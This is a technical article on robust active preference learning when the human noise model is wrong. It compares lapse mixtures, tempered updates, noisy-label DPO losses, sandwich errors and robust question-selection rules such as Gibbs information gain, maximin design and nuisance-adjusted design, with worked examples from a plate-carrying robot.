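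With the fourth answer, "incomparable", the robot cannot separate c from the conflict between the objectives, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged. β and the reward scale are similarly hard to separate. Drago and colleagues also prove that, with three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of individual rewards produce the same answers, although the total reward is still identifiable. Their model attributes "incomparable" answers only to conflict between objectives, so if a person gives that answer because the question is unclear or they have not paid attention, the robot would mistake this for conflict. The paper illustrates the theory in a gridworld and does not test it on people.

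### How far graded answers can calibrate β

Graded answers alone cannot determine the overall scale of a reward, because the thresholds can grow or shrink with the rewards. As with bare choices, the scale has to come from another source.

If a convention fixes the scale, as it does for the plate robot, "about equal" answers can help estimate β. The table shows the Fisher information about β from one answer, for a user with a β of 1 and a threshold of 1 in reward units.

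| Question | Answers allowed | Information about β |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | Two | 0 |
| Exact tie | Three, threshold known in reward units | 0.62 |
| Log-odds of 2.4 | Two | 0.44 |
| Log-odds of 2.4 | Three, threshold learned from the same questions | 0.47 |
| Log-odds of 2.4 | Three, after many near ties | 0.92 |

The second row is the ideal case, in which a tie gives more information about β than the best two-way question, but it requires knowing the threshold, which designers rarely do. The last row is more realistic. The robot cannot learn β or the threshold separately from near ties, but it can learn their product. Once it knows the product, each clear preference gives it about twice as much information about β as a two-way answer would. In the schedule of 60 questions, allowing "about equal" would therefore make the near ties useful for estimating β, but the robot would still need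 the clear preferences.

Comparing β across people or prompts is harder, because it requires a threshold that stays the same in reward units. Khorasani and colleagues prove a related result for a model in which each comparison has a known margin, which the model subtracts from the reward difference before dividing by the prompt's noise scale. The margins determine that scale only if no set of rewards could produce them all as differences. For three answers A, B and C, margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C do not determine it, because rewards of 2, 1 and 0 have those differences. If the margin for A over C is 1 instead, the scale is determined, because the first two differences would make the third 2.

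Hardly any real data meet this condition. Excluding comparisons of an answer with itself, no prompt in the HelpSteer2 training data met it, and only 12 of 22,756 in HelpSteer3 did, mainly because most prompts have just one pair of answers. Khorasani and colleagues instead predict each prompt's noise scale from its features. Their best method beat ordinary DPO 65% of the time with the learned scale and 57% with a constant one. But they do not claim that the scale measures annotators' noise, and they show that variation in answer length can change the scale even when nothing else differs.

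For now, graded answers are safer as a supplement to choices than as a way to compare the reliability of different people. To test whether they can support such comparisons, a designer could change the noise while keeping the rewards the same. For example, the robot could show each motion only briefly, and the designer could use clear preferences to confirm that β had fallen from 1 to 0.5. If people have a fixed threshold of 1 in reward units, "about equal" answers to near ties should fall from 46% to 24%. If they judge differences relative to their own uncertainty, the figure should stay at 46%. A hundred near ties in each condition would usually be enough to distinguish these two outcomes.

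## Likelihoods that tolerate a wrong noise model

Designers can often collect only two-way answers, but they can still change the likelihood term in the update, P(answer | query, w), or the loss that replaces it in training. Several modified versions limit the damage from a wrong noise model, though each is designed for particular errors, and few help when β is too high and the questions are near ties.

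### Limiting the cost of a lapse

A lapse mixture uses the lapse form of the choice model in the update, so every answer has a probability of at least λ/2. Suppose the true reward implies log-odds of 6 and the user gives the wrong answer. Under the plain logistic model, this answer lowers the true reward's log-likelihood by 6 nats. With a lapse rate λ of 4%, the answer has a probability of 2.2% and lowers the log-likelihood by 3.8 nats. The drop cannot exceed −ln(0.02), or 3.9 nats, however easy the question is.

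The mixture also limits how hard one mistake pulls on the estimate. At log-odds of 6, a wrong answer pulls about a tenth as hard as it does under the plain model. The coffee robot that learned a ratio of 8 instead of 12 would have learned 12 if it had assumed the right lapse rate.

Hosseini and colleagues describe an equivalent form, in which a fixed share of an annotator's answers are reversed. Reversing 2% of answers is the same as giving 4% at random, because half of random answers are right.

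The main drawback is that the lapse rate must also be set correctly. If the robot assumes a 4% lapse rate for a user who never lapses, it learns a reward difference of 3 as 3.5. For a difference of 6, it has no finite estimate, because the user is right 99.75% of the time and the mixture allows at most 98%. The log-likelihood can also have several peaks, so a search may stop at the wrong one.

With a 4% lapse rate, the mixture changes almost nothing near a tie, where the gradient from a wrong answer is still 96% as large as before. If the assumed β is 50% too high, this lapse rate raises the slope ratio only from 0.67 to 0.69. A lapse rate of 33% would correct the slope completely, but the robot's model would then predict that the user gets one in six of the easiest questions wrong.

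### Averaging over a prior on β

The robot can assign a prior probability to each value of β and average over the values instead of fixing one. Its beliefs about the reward become wider because they blend the beliefs it would hold under each β.

Suppose the robot considers β = 1 and β = 2 equally likely, has a nearly flat prior on the user's favourite speed, and asks "7 or 5?" 100 times. The user picks each speed 50 times. The robot would report a standard error of 0.20 m/s if it fixed β at 1, and 0.10 m/s if it fixed β at 2. After these answers, a robot that keeps both values considers β = 1 twice as likely as β = 2, because an even split is compatible with a wider range of favourite speeds when β is 1. It averages over the two values using these probabilities and reports a standard error of 0.17 m/s.

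Evenly split answers cannot push that ratio past two to one, even after 1,000 of them. If the true β is 1, the reported standard error stays about 13% too small however long the session lasts.

Questions on which the user has a clear preference help distinguish β = 1 from β = 2 quickly. For a user who favours 6 m/s, "5 or 3?" has a reward difference of 2, so the user picks 5 in 88% of answers if β is 1 and in 98% if β is 2. If the user picked 3 in two of twenty such answers, the odds on β = 1 would rise to about 12 to 1. If the user picked it in three, they would rise to about 90 to 1.

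Averaging over β also reduces the effect of the first surprising answer to an easy question, much as a lapse term does. But the robot lowers its estimate of β for every question, so it mistakes an occasionally careless user for a generally noisy one. A designer who expects occasional careless answers and doesn't know the user's general noise level needs both a lapse term and averaging.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

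Tempering makes every answer count for less:

new P(w) ∝ P(answer | query, w)^ω × old P(w)

Raising the likelihood to the power ω gives Bayes' rule when ω = 1. When ω = 0.5, two answers carry the weight that one would under Bayes' rule. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) treats this as a special case of a broader rule that replaces the likelihood with exp(−ω × loss), for any loss that measures how badly a candidate reward fits the answer.

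The table shows the cost of a wrong answer, in nats, under four likelihoods.

| Likelihood | Exact tie | Log-odds of 1 | Log-odds of 6 | Log-odds of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | 0.69 | 1.31 | 6.00 | 12.00 |
| 4% lapse rate | 0.69 | 1.28 | 3.80 | 3.91 |
| β halved | 0.69 | 0.97 | 3.05 | 6.00 |
| ω = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 3.00 | 6.00 |

Tempering resembles lowering β, and sometimes the two are equivalent. When the robot compares two equal and opposite reward functions, tempering with ω = 0.1 at β = 10 gives the same odds as using β = 1 without tempering. In the earlier example of ten answers that split 6–4 against the truth, either change lowers the robot's confidence in the wrong hypothesis from 99.995% to 73%.

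Lowering β generally moves the best-fitting reward, but tempering does not. When the robot assumed twice the true β and kept asking "6 or 4?", its estimate converged on 5.5 m/s. Lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 corrects the estimate to 6 m/s. Tempering with any ω changes only the reported uncertainty, so the estimate still converges on 5.5 m/s. After 100 answers, ω = 0.25 raises the standard error from 0.21 to 0.41 m/s, which makes 6 m/s look plausible, but with enough further answers the robot will rule it out.

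So tempering treats overconfidence, and it can do this near ties. When the robot centres each question on its latest estimate and has a flat prior, ω cancels out of the size of each step. The estimates and questions are the same as before, while the reported variance is divided by ω. By the earlier formula for the true variance, the reported variance is right in the long run if

ω = 2r − 1

where r is the slope ratio. For an assumed β that is 50% too high, this gives 1/3, and for the user who flips a coin at 67% of exact ties, 1/9. If r is 1/2 or less, no fixed power works, because the gap between true and reported variance keeps growing.

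The formula requires the designer to know r. A designer who knows that β is too high should correct β itself, which also improves the steps. Tempering makes more sense when the curve has the wrong shape and no value of β would fit.

Barlas and colleagues tested it on a simulated agent that compared ten pairs of baskets of goods. With ω = 0.6, errors were low whether the model was correct, some answers were corrupted, or the assumed noise distribution was wrong. Their method also changed which questions the learner asked, so the update may be only part of the reason errors were low.

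A drug-dosing experiment in the same paper shows the risk of tempering too much. With ω = 0.2 and a wrong model, predictions got worse as data accumulated, and larger values of ω improved them. An active learner starts without data, and few methods exist for choosing ω at that point.

### Using only the direction of the majority

A wrong β, a probit curve and random lapses all change the size of a majority without reversing it, so none of them affects a learner that uses only which option the majority chose.

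*The Sign Estimator* looks for the reward that agrees with as many answers as possible, rather than the one that makes them most probable. Suppose the robot asks "6 or 4?" three times as often as "8 or 6?". With the wrong β, the logistic fit gave a favourite speed of 5.7 m/s. The majorities show only that the favourite is between 5 and 7 m/s, whatever the mix of questions. If the true reward predicts every majority correctly, no mix can make another reward fit better, although several may fit equally well.

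The estimator depends on near ties because they narrow the range. The theory requires a supply of questions whose feature differences are close to zero in every direction, and it requires people's tastes to be symmetric around the average. Under these and some milder conditions, the estimator recovers the direction of the average weights, but not their scale.

The error shrinks slowly, with the cube root of the number of answers. Reducing it tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many answers, compared with 100 times as many for a correctly specified logistic model. The proof assumes that questions are drawn independently, so it doesn't cover active selection. Finding the exact optimum is computationally intractable in general, so the paper uses a smooth approximation.

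The test used 200 simulated people based on survey interviews, and GPT-4o-mini supplied their preferences between chatbot answers. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the learned and true average weights was 41°, compared with 63° for a logistic fit. Disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from about 12% with the logistic fit to 8%. The simulated tastes were not symmetric, so the method tolerated some violation of its symmetry assumption.

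The sign estimator corrects Xing's example, in which the logistic model ranked B above A although the majority was right about every pair. It does not tolerate every violation, however. In the earlier population, where a slight majority of answers favoured A although B had the higher average reward, it would also choose A.

Zhang and Ying assume less about the curve, requiring it to rise everywhere, be symmetric between the two options and have a positive slope at a tie. Their method compares two policies by majority vote. Under their bound, halving the slope at a tie quadruples the number of votes needed to keep the same voting error. An indifference threshold or a lean towards one option breaks these assumptions.

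Targeting the right direction does not by itself make a learner robust. Zhao and Jun's rule, for example, targets the right direction but still relies on the logistic curve.

### Training losses for flipped labels

Researchers who train language models usually describe noise as flipped labels, where each recorded preference has some probability ε of being reversed. *PORT* (2026) groups the resulting variants of DPO into those that smooth labels, those that filter out suspicious pairs and those that reweight them.

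Label smoothing, known here as cDPO, trains on a blend of the recorded label and its opposite:

(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label + ε × loss for the opposite label

The debiased loss, rDPO, subtracts the opposite label instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives it as

[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

The change of sign matters a great deal. The table shows the log-odds each loss would learn from unlimited answers if 20% of labels were flipped and the designer knew that rate.

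| True log-odds | Plain loss | Label smoothing | Debiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.38 | 0.75 | 6 |

Flipped labels shrink the learned reward differences. Label smoothing guards against extreme confidence when data are few, but it shrinks the differences further. The debiased loss corrects the shrinkage, including near ties, provided that flips are what flattened the curve and ε is right. However, if a pair appears only once, the debiased loss with ε = 0.2 keeps increasing that pair's reward difference without limit, at a rate that never falls to zero.

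*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) compared such losses on Llama-2-7B after flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. The losses included Dr.DPO, which gives less weight to pairs that look unreliable, and the paper's own PACMR-DPO, which learns the weights by checking whether the model's preference stays the same when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. GPT-5.1 compared 800 outputs from each model with those of plain DPO trained on the same labels. A score of 1 means equal numbers of wins and losses.

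| Loss | Summaries (20%, 30%, 40% flipped) | Dialogue (20%, 30%, 40% flipped) |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 0.78, 0.76, 0.85 | 0.79, 0.79, 0.91 |
| Debiased | 1.33, 1.41, 1.41 | 1.25, 1.33, 1.22 |
| Dr.DPO | 1.44, 1.52, 1.37 | 1.40, 1.44, 1.24 |
| PACMR-DPO | 1.48, 1.53, 1.50 | 1.45, 1.61, 1.24 |

Label smoothing performed worse than plain DPO at every noise level, perhaps because it shrinks differences that are already too small. It may also have kept the model closer to its starting point, in which case retuning DPO's coefficient could recover some of the lost performance. Learned weights don't always clearly separate flipped pairs from unflipped ones. With 20% of the summary labels flipped, unflipped pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33, but with 40% of the dialogue labels flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50.

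*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) found the same weakness in label smoothing without adding any noise. Label smoothing did worse than plain DPO in 18 of 21 combinations of model and test. The paper's method uses the model's current reward difference to treat each label as a mixture of correct, flipped and tied. It then reinforces the label, reverses it or pushes the difference towards zero.

The tied state is meant for questions like those an active learner selects. When Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with exact ties, their method's advantage over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 percentage points. But the method uses the model's current estimates to decide which answers to reverse. If an active learner's estimate is wrong, it needs answers that contradict that estimate, and the method is most likely to treat those answers as flips. With 20% of labels flipped, the method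 gave a flipped pair a higher flip score than an unflipped one about 73% of the time.

ROPO, another method in their comparison, combines filtering with a loss based on the logistic curve itself instead of its logarithm. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) classifies this loss as symmetric, meaning that the losses for a label and its opposite sum to a constant. If the constant is 1 and 20% of labels are flipped, the expected loss is 0.6 times the clean loss plus 0.2. The flips therefore don't change which reward is best, and the designer doesn't need to know the flip rate ε. The loss is essentially a smoothed version of the sign estimator and likewise discards the size of each difference.

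ROPO held up well with 30% of labels flipped, beating a DPO model trained on clean labels in 57% of comparisons. Dr.DPO beat the same model in 34% and PLC-DPO in 62%. That test had only 80 questions and one run per method. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, ROPO's win rate against plain DPO averaged 47% and fell as low as 13%.

These experiments used fixed datasets and flipped labels at random, regardless of how close the options were, which suits methods that assume a single flip rate. Filtering could be especially wasteful for an active learner. Filtered DPO, one of the methods *PORT* lists, drops pairs whose estimated reward difference is small, so a robot that asks about near ties would discard most of the data it collected.

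### Why the sandwich correction misses the overconfidence

Statisticians have a standard way to repair the reported uncertainty of a misspecified model while leaving the estimate alone. The sandwich estimator replaces the variance that the model predicts with one based on how far the answers actually fell from its predictions. For one unknown,

sandwich variance = (sum of squared scores) / (sum of curvatures)²

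The plate robot's questions compare two speeds that are 2 m/s apart. The answer is 1 for the faster speed and 0 for the slower one, and p is the predicted probability that the answer is 1. The score of an answer is then β × (answer − p), and the curvature is β² × p(1 − p).

At a predicted tie, p is 1/2. Whichever speed the user picks, the prediction misses by exactly 1/2, so the squared score is β²/4. The curvature is also β²/4. After n answers,

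sandwich variance = (nβ²/4) / (nβ²/4)² = 4/(nβ²)

This is the variance the robot had already reported. When the model predicts a tie between two options, the person's answer always looks exactly as noisy as predicted, even if β is badly wrong.

In the earlier example where the user's β is 1 and the robot assumes 1.5, the sandwich estimator would therefore give the same standard error the robot reports, 0.13 m/s, although the true one is about 0.21 m/s. If the robot had instead asked a user who favours 6 m/s the fixed question "7 or 5?" 100 times, the estimate would vary by 0.13 m/s from session to session. The sandwich formula leaves out the extra uncertainty because it treats the questions as given, while adaptive selection carries each error forward into the next question.

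Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022), in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, prove that a similar failure occurs in health studies where an algorithm uses everyone's past outcomes to choose each person's next treatment. The standard sandwich estimator can understate the variance because pooling makes one person's data depend on another's. Their corrected version accounts for this dependence, even if the algorithm's model is wrong. It assumes that the number of people grows while the number of decisions per person stays fixed, so it could suit a system that questions many annotators in a few rounds, but not a robot that asks one user more and more questions.

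Away from ties, the sandwich estimator can correct the standard error but not the estimate. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, argues that there is little reason to use it in models of choice, because a wrong model usually makes the estimate converge on the wrong value. The robot that keeps asking "6 or 4?" would get an accurate standard error for an estimate of about 5.5 m/s when the favourite is 6. According to *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012), if the model is nearly correct, the ordinary standard errors are too, so the correction is unlikely to help much.

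A more direct check is to run several short sessions with the same user, each starting from a different speed and using only its own answers. Errors then cannot carry over between sessions, so the spread of the final estimates shows how uncertain an estimate from a session of that length is. Four sessions of 25 questions would give only a rough figure, but unlike the sandwich estimator, they could reveal a standard error that is several times too small.

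## Choosing questions that stay useful when the model is wrong

A robust likelihood cannot replace the answers to questions the robot never asked. In the earlier example, a robot that assumed β = 20 asked about pair A, which was nearly tied, instead of pair B, which had a much larger reward difference, and learned almost nothing. Several methods allow for errors in the model when choosing questions. Of the four most recent, Gibbs information gain and nuisance-adjusted design were tested on preferences in their papers, while R-IDeA and maximin design were tested only on other problems, such as regression.

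### Random questions and reweighting

The simplest precaution is to draw some questions at random from the comparisons that the learned reward will later have to predict. This limits how far active selection can distort the mix. Reweighting can then correct the distortion that remains. When the robot fits the reward, it multiplies the log-likelihood of each answer by

weight = question's share of the target mix / its share of the questions asked

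In the earlier example where the robot assumed twice the user's true β, asking "6 or 4?" three times as often as "8 or 6?" moved the estimate from the correct 6 m/s to 5.7. Weighting each answer to "6 or 4?" by 2/3 and each answer to "8 or 6?" by 2 makes the two questions count equally, and the estimate converges on 6 m/s again.

The price is extra variance, because a few answers now count for a lot. A common measure is the effective number of answers:

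effective number = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

With the three-to-one mix, 100 reweighted answers are as informative as 75 answers from a balanced mix. If 95 of the 100 questions had been "6 or 4?", they would be as informative as only 19. Reweighting the three-to-one mix raises the standard error after 100 answers from 0.23 to 0.28 m/s, but the typical error, including bias, falls from 0.36 to 0.28 m/s. With fewer than about 37 answers, reweighting would increase the typical error.

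Weighting the answers cannot correct for questions the robot never asks. An acquisition rule that always takes the top-scoring question gives every other question a probability of zero, and the weights are undefined because they divide by that probability. Choosing some questions at random solves this problem. If the robot draws 20% of its questions from the target mix, no weight exceeds 5, and the effective number of answers is at least 20% of the actual number.

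Reweighting also recovers only the reward that the wrong model would have learned from the target mix. If that mix is lopsided, the estimate stays biased. If the user leans towards the first option and the robot always shows the faster speed first, the estimate is too high on both questions, so no set of weights can correct it. Reweighting doesn't correct overconfidence either. In the example, the robot's formula gives a standard error of 0.23 m/s for the reweighted estimate, but the true error is 0.28 m/s.

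Tang and colleagues cite Sugiyama (2005), Bach (2006) and Farquhar and colleagues (2021) among those who found that a wrong model can make an active learner collect poor data. They note that reweighting has worked well against mismatched data, but they did not include it in their comparison.

### R-IDeA

Tang and colleagues instead try to correct the mix while the learner is still choosing. Their rule, R-IDeA, builds on the split of prediction error described earlier, in which the learned model's distance from the best available model can add to that model's own error or partly cancel it. To score a question, the learner follows these steps:

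1. Calculate the expected information gain as usual.
2. Measure how far the questions asked so far are from the target mix, and how far they would be after adding this question. Multiply the gain by 1 − λ × (distance after / distance before), where λ sets the importance of a representative mix.
3. Train a second predictor on the same answers, with a penalty whenever its predictions come within a distance τ of the main model's. This predictor stands in for the unknown best model.
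4. Multiply the score by a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with the gap between the two predictors on this question.

The plate robot illustrates Step 2. Suppose it has asked "6 or 4?" three times and "8 or 6?" once, and the target is an equal mix. If distance is the gap between the actual and target shares, it is now 0.25. Another "8 or 6?" would reduce it to 0.1, and another "6 or 4?" would raise it to 0.3. With λ = 0.5, the multipliers are 0.8 and 0.4, so the robot asks "8 or 6?" unless "6 or 4?" has more than twice the information gain.

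Steps 3 and 4 are meant to select questions where the learner's estimation error adds to the model's own error, since new answers should help most there. But the size of the gap between the predictors doesn't reliably indicate the direction of the model's error. For example, if the learned model's prediction is 3 higher than the best model's, and the best model's is 1 lower than the truth, the gap is large even though the errors partly cancel.

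Tang and colleagues tested the rule by fitting a straight line to a curve, locating the sources of a signal and choosing when to take blood samples after a dose of a drug. When the model was wrong, R-IDeA had the lowest prediction error in all three problems. But in the location and drug problems, its questions were the least representative of any method's, so a representative mix cannot explain its success there.

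Barlas and colleagues ran R-IDeA with its recommended settings on problems where the measurements contained outliers. It did worse than ordinary information gain at matching the true distribution of outcomes in both linear regression and drug sampling. R-IDeA leaves Bayes' rule unchanged, so a corrupted measurement still has its full effect on the learner's beliefs. A reward learner would face the same problem when people lapse on easy questions.

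### Gibbs information gain

Barlas and colleagues change the update and the choice of questions together. Their update can raise the likelihood to a power ω, as described earlier, and their acquisition rule predicts how far this tempered update would move the learner's beliefs. For a comparison, the learner first gives each possible answer a weight:

weight of answer a ∝ Σ P(w) × P(a | query, w)^ω

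The sum runs over the candidate rewards w. For each answer, the learner then calculates the KL divergence between its tempered new beliefs and its old ones. Averaging these divergences using the weights gives the Gibbs expected information gain.

If a question's reward difference is either +d or −d, this score equals the ordinary information gain with β multiplied by ω. Setting ω = 0.5 cuts the score to about a quarter near a tie but barely lowers it for a very easy question. The rule therefore moves the learner away from near ties if easier questions are available.

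In the earlier test with baskets of goods, the simulated people answered on a slider from 0 to 1, and the researchers repeated each condition 50 times. In one condition, each reading had a 40% chance of being corrupted by a sharp shift towards 0. In another, the true noise was 4 or 10 times the level the learner assumed. The table shows the root-mean-square prediction error, with ω = 0.6 for the tempered update.

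| Choice of questions | Update | Correct model | Corrupted readings | Noise set too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary information gain | Bayes | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.346 |
| Ordinary information gain | Tempered | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.354 |
| Gibbs information gain | Tempered | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.322 |
| Random | Tempered | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.354 |

When readings were corrupted, tempering the update while keeping the ordinary questions helped only a little. Most of the improvement came from asking different questions, but random questions did about as well as those with the highest Gibbs gain. The benefit may therefore come from avoiding questions chosen by wrongly trusting the model.

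Setting the noise too low most closely matches assuming too high a β. The differences in that column could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.025, so the test gives no clear evidence that Gibbs gain protects against a wrong β. The test also used slider readings as answers, which carry more information than a choice between two options.

The method also has practical drawbacks. Choosing ten questions and updating beliefs took more than two hours of computing, although ordinary information gain took nearly as long. In the drug problem, Barlas and colleagues used a different robust loss and ω = 0.2. When the model was correct, this version's mismatch with the true outcomes was about three times that of the standard method.

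### Maximin design

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, derive a similar update from a game. The learner chooses a question, and an imaginary opponent called nature changes the probabilities of rewards and answers to make that question as uninformative as possible. Nature must keep the average KL divergence between its altered model and the learner's model within a set limit. Without this limit, nature could make every answer independent of the reward, so no question would provide information about the reward.

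The researchers turn the budget into a parameter α between 0 and 1, which falls as the budget grows. The score of a question then has a closed form:

maximin score = α/(α − 1) × ln Σₐ [Σ P(w) × P(a | query, w)^α]^(1/α)

The outer sum is over answers and the inner sum is over candidate rewards. As α approaches 1, the score becomes the ordinary expected information gain. The best update against nature's choice raises the likelihood to the power α, so tempering follows from the game and isn't a separate decision.

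When α is close to 1, the score is approximately the ordinary gain minus (1 − α)/2 times the variance of the information gained. The rule therefore penalises questions whose answers are usually very informative but occasionally badly misleading.

The table gives both rules' scores, in nats, for pairs A and B from the earlier example and for a new pair C. The robot assumes β = 20, but the user's β is 1.

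| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward difference | +0.2 or −0.2 | +2 or −2 | +0.5 or −0.5 |
| Robot's confidence in the sign | 50% | 75% | 65% |
| Ordinary gain, β = 20 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Gibbs gain, ω = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Maximin score, α = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary gain, correct β of 1 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

If only A and B are available, ordinary information gain selects A, a question that would be almost useless. Both robust rules select B, Gibbs gain by a clear margin and the maximin rule by a narrow one.

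In pair A, the robot expects the user to choose the better option 98% of the time. With α = 0.5, nature lowers this to 88%, which takes 0.13 nats of divergence. In pair B, an error is almost impossible under the assumed β, so nature instead changes the rewards so that the robot's guess about the sign is right 90% of the time rather than 75%. This leaves less to learn from the answer.

Both rules fail when pair C is added. All three scores then rank C highest, although B would yield about nine times as much information. Halving an assumed β of 20 still leaves it far too high. Gibbs gain ranks B highest only if ω is 0.4 or less, and the maximin rule does so only if α is about 0.13 or less. A user whose β is 1 judges pair A correctly only 55% of the time. That is 1.13 nats from the robot's model, so a designer would have to allow for a very large error to cover this user. A designer who suspected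 such a large error could assume a lower β instead.

Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the rule on a linear regression and an A/B test, but not on preferences. The regression's outcomes had more extreme values than the model allowed. In the A/B test, an experimenter divides 100 people between two versions of something and counts the successes. Lowering α improved the calibration of the learner's beliefs in both problems. In the regression, it reduced the error of the best design only from 0.257 to 0.247. In the A/B test, the error fell from 0.106 to 0.071, partly because of the tempered update.

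On the A/B test at α = 0.147, the maximin rule had an error of 0.071 and Gibbs gain had an error of 0.076. But the maximin rule assigned nobody to version A, while Gibbs gain assigned 39 people to it. Because beliefs about the two versions were independent, the experimenter could learn nothing about version A from the maximin design. A cautious rule can therefore lower the average error by collecting no data on a question that matters.

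The score is usually too complex to calculate exactly, and picking the question with the highest noisy estimate tends to select one whose score is overestimated. Abdulsamad and colleagues therefore choose questions at random, giving higher probability to those with higher estimated scores. In a ten-dimensional regression, this reduced the average gap to the best score from 0.28 to 0.02. Random selection also provides the probabilities needed for reweighting, although the setting they used favoured the top scores so strongly that most of the weights would be enormous.

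### Counting the information left after the nuisance

Tempering treats all of the model's predictions with the same suspicion. A designer who knows what kind of error to expect can be more selective. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* does this for language models that judge answers in place of people. It assumes that

judge's log-odds = feature difference × reward weights + deviation feature × deviation size

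The deviation feature might be a difference in length, for example. The size of the deviation is unknown, so the learner has to estimate it along with the reward. A question is of little use if changing the reward would affect the answer in the same way as changing the deviation.

The method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design, removes this overlap. Let A be the Fisher information about the reward, D the information about the deviation, and C the information they share. The information left for the reward is then

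effective information = A − C²/D

With several unknowns, A, C and D become matrices and the same calculation gives the Schur complement, A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ. This resembles the psi-marginal method, which also scores a question only by what it reveals about the target.

The paper proves the difference with a two-parameter example, illustrated here with specific numbers. The reward and deviation features are 4 and 2 for Type 1 questions, and 2 and −4 for Type 2 questions. All answers are close to 50–50, so each entry of the information matrix is the product of two features divided by 4.

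| Share of type 1 | A | C | D | Effective information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 67% | 3 | 0.67 | 2 | 2.78 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A rule that uses only A selects only type 1 questions. Their answers determine only the sum of 4 × reward weight and 2 × deviation size, so they can't separate the reward weight from the deviation size. The adjusted rule selects type 1 questions two-thirds of the time. If the learner also has one human label for each judge label, ignoring the deviation when choosing questions makes the variance of the reward estimate 2.1 times as large.

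To choose questions from a pool of comparisons, the learner first estimates the deviation feature from past comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled. It then calculates each candidate's information matrix and looks for the set of questions that minimises the expected loss from acting on the learned reward, a loss that gives more weight to errors that would change the policy. It uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm to find fractional shares, rounds these to whole questions, and swaps questions where that helps. Finally, it collects the labels and fits the reward and the deviation together. The learner fixes the whole set before seeing any new answers, so early mistakes cannot influence later questions.

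*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* reports tests on Chatbot Arena, using human votes and archived judgments from 17 language models. The tests covered 15 combinations of budgets and 15 random splits of the data. They measured proxy policy regret, which is the loss from using the policy implied by the learned reward, judged against a reward fitted to separate human votes.

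| Choice of questions | Mean proxy regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Most uncertain answers | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Policy-weighted, ignoring the deviation | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Nuisance-adjusted | 1.99 | 58.27% |

The adjusted rule reduced mean regret by 29.1% compared with the matched rule that ignored the deviation when choosing questions, although both rules fitted the deviation afterwards. The reduction was 18.9% compared with D-optimal design. Accuracy barely changed, because the regret was already small and a better probability estimate often leaves the predicted winner the same.

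Choosing the questions whose answers the learner was least certain about did worse than choosing at random, and worse than collecting no new labels. Every method fitted the same model of the deviation, so the choice of questions caused the difference. This result is consistent with the case against seeking predicted ties for their own sake, but the cause may be too little information about the reward rather than a bias near ties. Regret was even higher, at 18.25, when only the new human labels were used, which shows how unstable the fit was with little data.

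The adjusted rule beat the matched rule for 15 of the 17 judges and tended to help most when the judge's deviation overlapped strongly with the reward. Its advantage shrank as the number of judge labels grew. With 1,024 judge labels and at least 256 human labels, D-optimal design did slightly better on average, though the difference could be due to chance.

The adjusted rule uses the estimated deviation feature to choose questions, so errors in that feature can make it choose badly. This happens in the paper's simulation with 960 human labels and 960 judge labels. The table shows the adjusted rule's error minus the matched rule's, with both multiplied by the number of judge labels.

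| Past comparisons used to learn the deviation | Difference in error |
|---|---|
| 240 | +1.59 |
| 480 | +0.77 |
| 960 | −0.04 |
| 1,920 | −0.45 |

The adjustment made the results worse with 240 or 480 past comparisons, made no clear difference with 960, and helped only with 1,920. In the Chatbot Arena test, the researchers learned the deviation from 8,575 past comparisons, which they did not count towards the budgets of at most 512 human labels. A project without that much past data might not see the same gain.

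### From biased judges to noisy people

The same calculation applies to human noise if the designer can describe the suspected error with a few parameters. Suppose the plate robot always shows the faster speed first, its two speeds are always 2 m/s apart, and the user may lean towards the first option. A higher favourite speed and a stronger lean then have the same effect on every answer, so the effective information about the favourite is zero. If the robot randomises the order, the lean favours the faster speed in about half the questions and the slower speed in the rest. When the user likes the two speeds almost equally, C is zero, so the robot loses no information about the favourite by also estimating the lean.

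An unknown β works similarly, with the reward difference in place of the deviation feature. For a user who favours 6 m/s and has a β of 1, the questions "6 or 4?" and "5 or 3?" lose 89% of their information about the favourite speed when the robot also has to learn β. This is why learning β tripled the standard error for these questions earlier.

Omitting a real deviation from the model of the judge increases the learner's error much more than including an unnecessary one. In another simulation from the paper, with 3,840 judge labels, a learner with the correct deviation model had a scaled error of 0.70. Adding an unnecessary second deviation feature raised this to 0.76, while leaving out the deviation raised it to 27.6. With six deviation features, however, the model could explain any pattern in the judge's answers, so the labels provided no information about the reward and the error rose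 to 4.0.

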